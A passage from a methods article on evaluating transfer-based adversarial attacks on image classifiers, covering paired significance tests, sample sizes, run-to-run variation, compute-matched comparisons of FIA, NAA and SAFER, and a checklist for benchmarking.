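A test on 1,000 images is a sample, and another 1,000 images would give a slightly different success rate. If the true rate is $p$ and there are $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

for a rate of 80%, or 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is about twice that on either side, so it runs from 77.5% to 82.5%.

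For transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, Zhang and colleagues report 85.0% for NAA and 83.2% for FIA. If each attack had its own sample of images, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points. The 1.8-point gap would then be about 1.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 27% of the time.

But both attacks ran on the same images, and a paired test makes use of that. Most images tell us nothing about which attack is better, because both attacks succeed or both fail. Let $b$ be the number of images on which only NAA succeeds and $c$ the number on which only FIA does. If the attacks were equally good, each of these images would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, so the tester can use McNemar's test:

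$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} .$$

A gap of 1.8 points fixes $b - c$ at 18 images. The result depends on the sum, which neither paper reports. Here are four possibilities:

| Only NAA succeeds | Only FIA succeeds | Sum | $z$ | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 21 | 60 | 2.3 | 2% |
| 59 | 41 | 100 | 1.8 | 7% |
| 109 | 91 | 200 | 1.3 | 20% |
| 143 | 125 | 268 | 1.1 | 27% |

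The last row applies if the two attacks succeed independently, and it gives the same answer as the unpaired calculation. But FIA and NAA lower nearly the same loss at the same layer, so they probably succeed on mostly the same images, and the true sum may be well below 200. If it is 84 or less, the gap is significant at the usual 5% level.

The same reasoning tells a tester how many images to use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $d$ at the 5% level, the test needs roughly

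$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \, q}{d^2}$$

images, where $q$ is the share of images on which exactly one attack succeeds. With $q = 0.1$ and a gap of 1.8 points, that is about 2,400. The customary 1,000 images are too few for the gaps that now separate many feature-level attacks on ordinary targets.

Random masks add a second kind of chance variation, which the test above doesn't cover if each attack runs only once. Luo and colleagues accidentally give some idea of its size, because SAFER appears both in their main results and in their ablation, apparently with the same settings. Its success rate on Inc-v3<sub>ens3</sub> is 50.5% in one and 52.5% in the other. On the other six unseen targets, the two figures differ by 0.3 to 0.9 points. SAFER's lead over NAA on Inc-v3<sub>ens3</sub> in the main results is only 0.6 points, so a second run could easily widen or reverse it. Some of the variation may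 have another source, though, because the MI-FGSM results in the two tables also differ, by up to 1.5 points, and MI-FGSM uses no random masks. (The ablation's version without alterations appears to be MI-FGSM.)

Counting wins across many targets can't replace these tests. In Zhang and colleagues' main results, NAA beats FIA on all 32 pairs of a local model and an unseen target. The pairs aren't independent, because the results come from only 1,000 images, four local models and one implementation of each attack. A poor setting in the FIA implementation could affect many pairs at once. The 32 wins are therefore weaker evidence than 32 independent wins, which would have odds of more than 4 billion to one against them if the attacks were equally good. In the 2025 rerun, NAA won on only 19 of 28 pairs.

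A significance test doesn't detect unfair settings either. The original 14.4-point lead on Inc-v3<sub>ens3</sub> is more than six standard errors even without pairing, too large to be explained by chance, but more than half of it disappeared in the rerun.

### Equal computation

FIA and NAA take the same number of gradients, but comparisons with other attacks are often uneven. The benchmark runs every attack for ten steps, which doesn't equalise computation because attacks differ in how many gradients they take per step. At the settings in Luo and colleagues' paper, DIM takes one gradient per step, Admix, which blends in other images, takes 15, and SSA, which alters the image's frequencies at random, takes 20. Over ten steps, the totals are 10, 150 and 200.

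Simply counting gradients overstates the cost of a feature-level attack. To compute a weight gradient, the program runs the image forward through the whole network but goes backward only as far as the chosen layer. An attack step involves only the layers before the chosen one, in both directions. Suppose a share $s$ of the network's computation lies before that layer, and a backward pass costs about as much as a forward pass. In units of one full gradient, the cost of FIA or NAA, with 30 weight gradients and ten attack steps, is then

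$$30 \Big( 1 - \frac{s}{2} \Big) + 10 s = 30 - 5s ,$$

or between 25 and 30 full gradients instead of 40. This assumes that the program skips the layers it doesn't need, which not every implementation does. The appendix to the FIA paper gave MI-FGSM 40 steps to match FIA's cost, which was slightly generous by this measure.

Adding steps may be the wrong use of the extra computation, since MI-FGSM transferred worse to most targets with 40 steps than with ten. A better match would be DIM run for ten steps, with the gradient at each step averaged over three random versions of the image. This requires 30 full gradients and gives the output loss the same benefit from averaging that FIA's weights get. If FIA still transferred better, there would be stronger evidence that the gain comes from the middle layer and its weights.

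In the benchmark, even without the extra computation, DIM with ten gradients beats NAA on all 12 unseen targets and FIA on ten of them. The order is reversed in the FIA paper. With Inception-v3 as the source model, FIA reaches 83.5% on Inception-v4 and DIM reaches 64.6%. With ResNet-152 as the source, FIA also leads, by 5.0 points on Inception-v3 and 3.1 on VGG-16. This conflict is another reason to check the settings used on ResNet-50 before attributing the weaker results to the weights.

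Plotting each attack's success rate against the number of full gradients it uses is the most informative way to report compute. A single point per attack can make a method look better or worse than it is. If a new weighting reaches 80% with 300 gradients and FIA reaches 78% with 30, the new weighting might be better, or FIA might do just as well with 300. Running FIA with 300 masked copies and the new method with 30 would show which.

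Computing the weights also takes a smaller share of the attack's total computation when the attacker adds a transformation that requires many gradients. With SSA, an attack computes 200 gradients for its steps, and the weights add at most 30 more. Luo and colleagues ran FIA, RPA, NAA and SAFER from Inception-v3 with such transformations added. SAFER beat the best of the other three by an average of 3.9 points with DIM, 3.0 with Admix and 2.8 with SSA. A gain that remains when strong transformations are added is more useful to a tester than a gain over plain momentum, because real attackers can combine methods too.

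### A checklist

For a reader judging a claim that a new weighting transfers better, or a tester preparing one:

1. Reproduce at least one published result for each rival before changing anything. If the difference is more than about three points, find the cause first.

2. Give every method the same number of trials to choose its layer and settings, on validation models that don't appear in the final test. State all the settings, including the rivals'.

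3. Include MI-FGSM, DIM, FIA and the strongest recent attacks on the loss, which in the 2026 benchmark were BFA and P2FA. Add a version of the new attack with the old weights and everything else unchanged.

4. Use at least one local model each from the VGG, ResNet and Inception families, and check that every attack's white-box success rate is close to its published level.

5. Test on convolutional networks, transformers and strongly defended models. Report each target separately, with its error rate on clean images, and keep the local model out of every average.

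6. Publish which images each attack fooled, so that others can run a paired test. Repeat attacks with random masks or noise at least three times.

7. Count full gradients per image, and show success at several levels of computation.

8. Report the average size of the perturbations as well as the budget. Attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in how visible their changes are, and those that transfer better are often easier to see.
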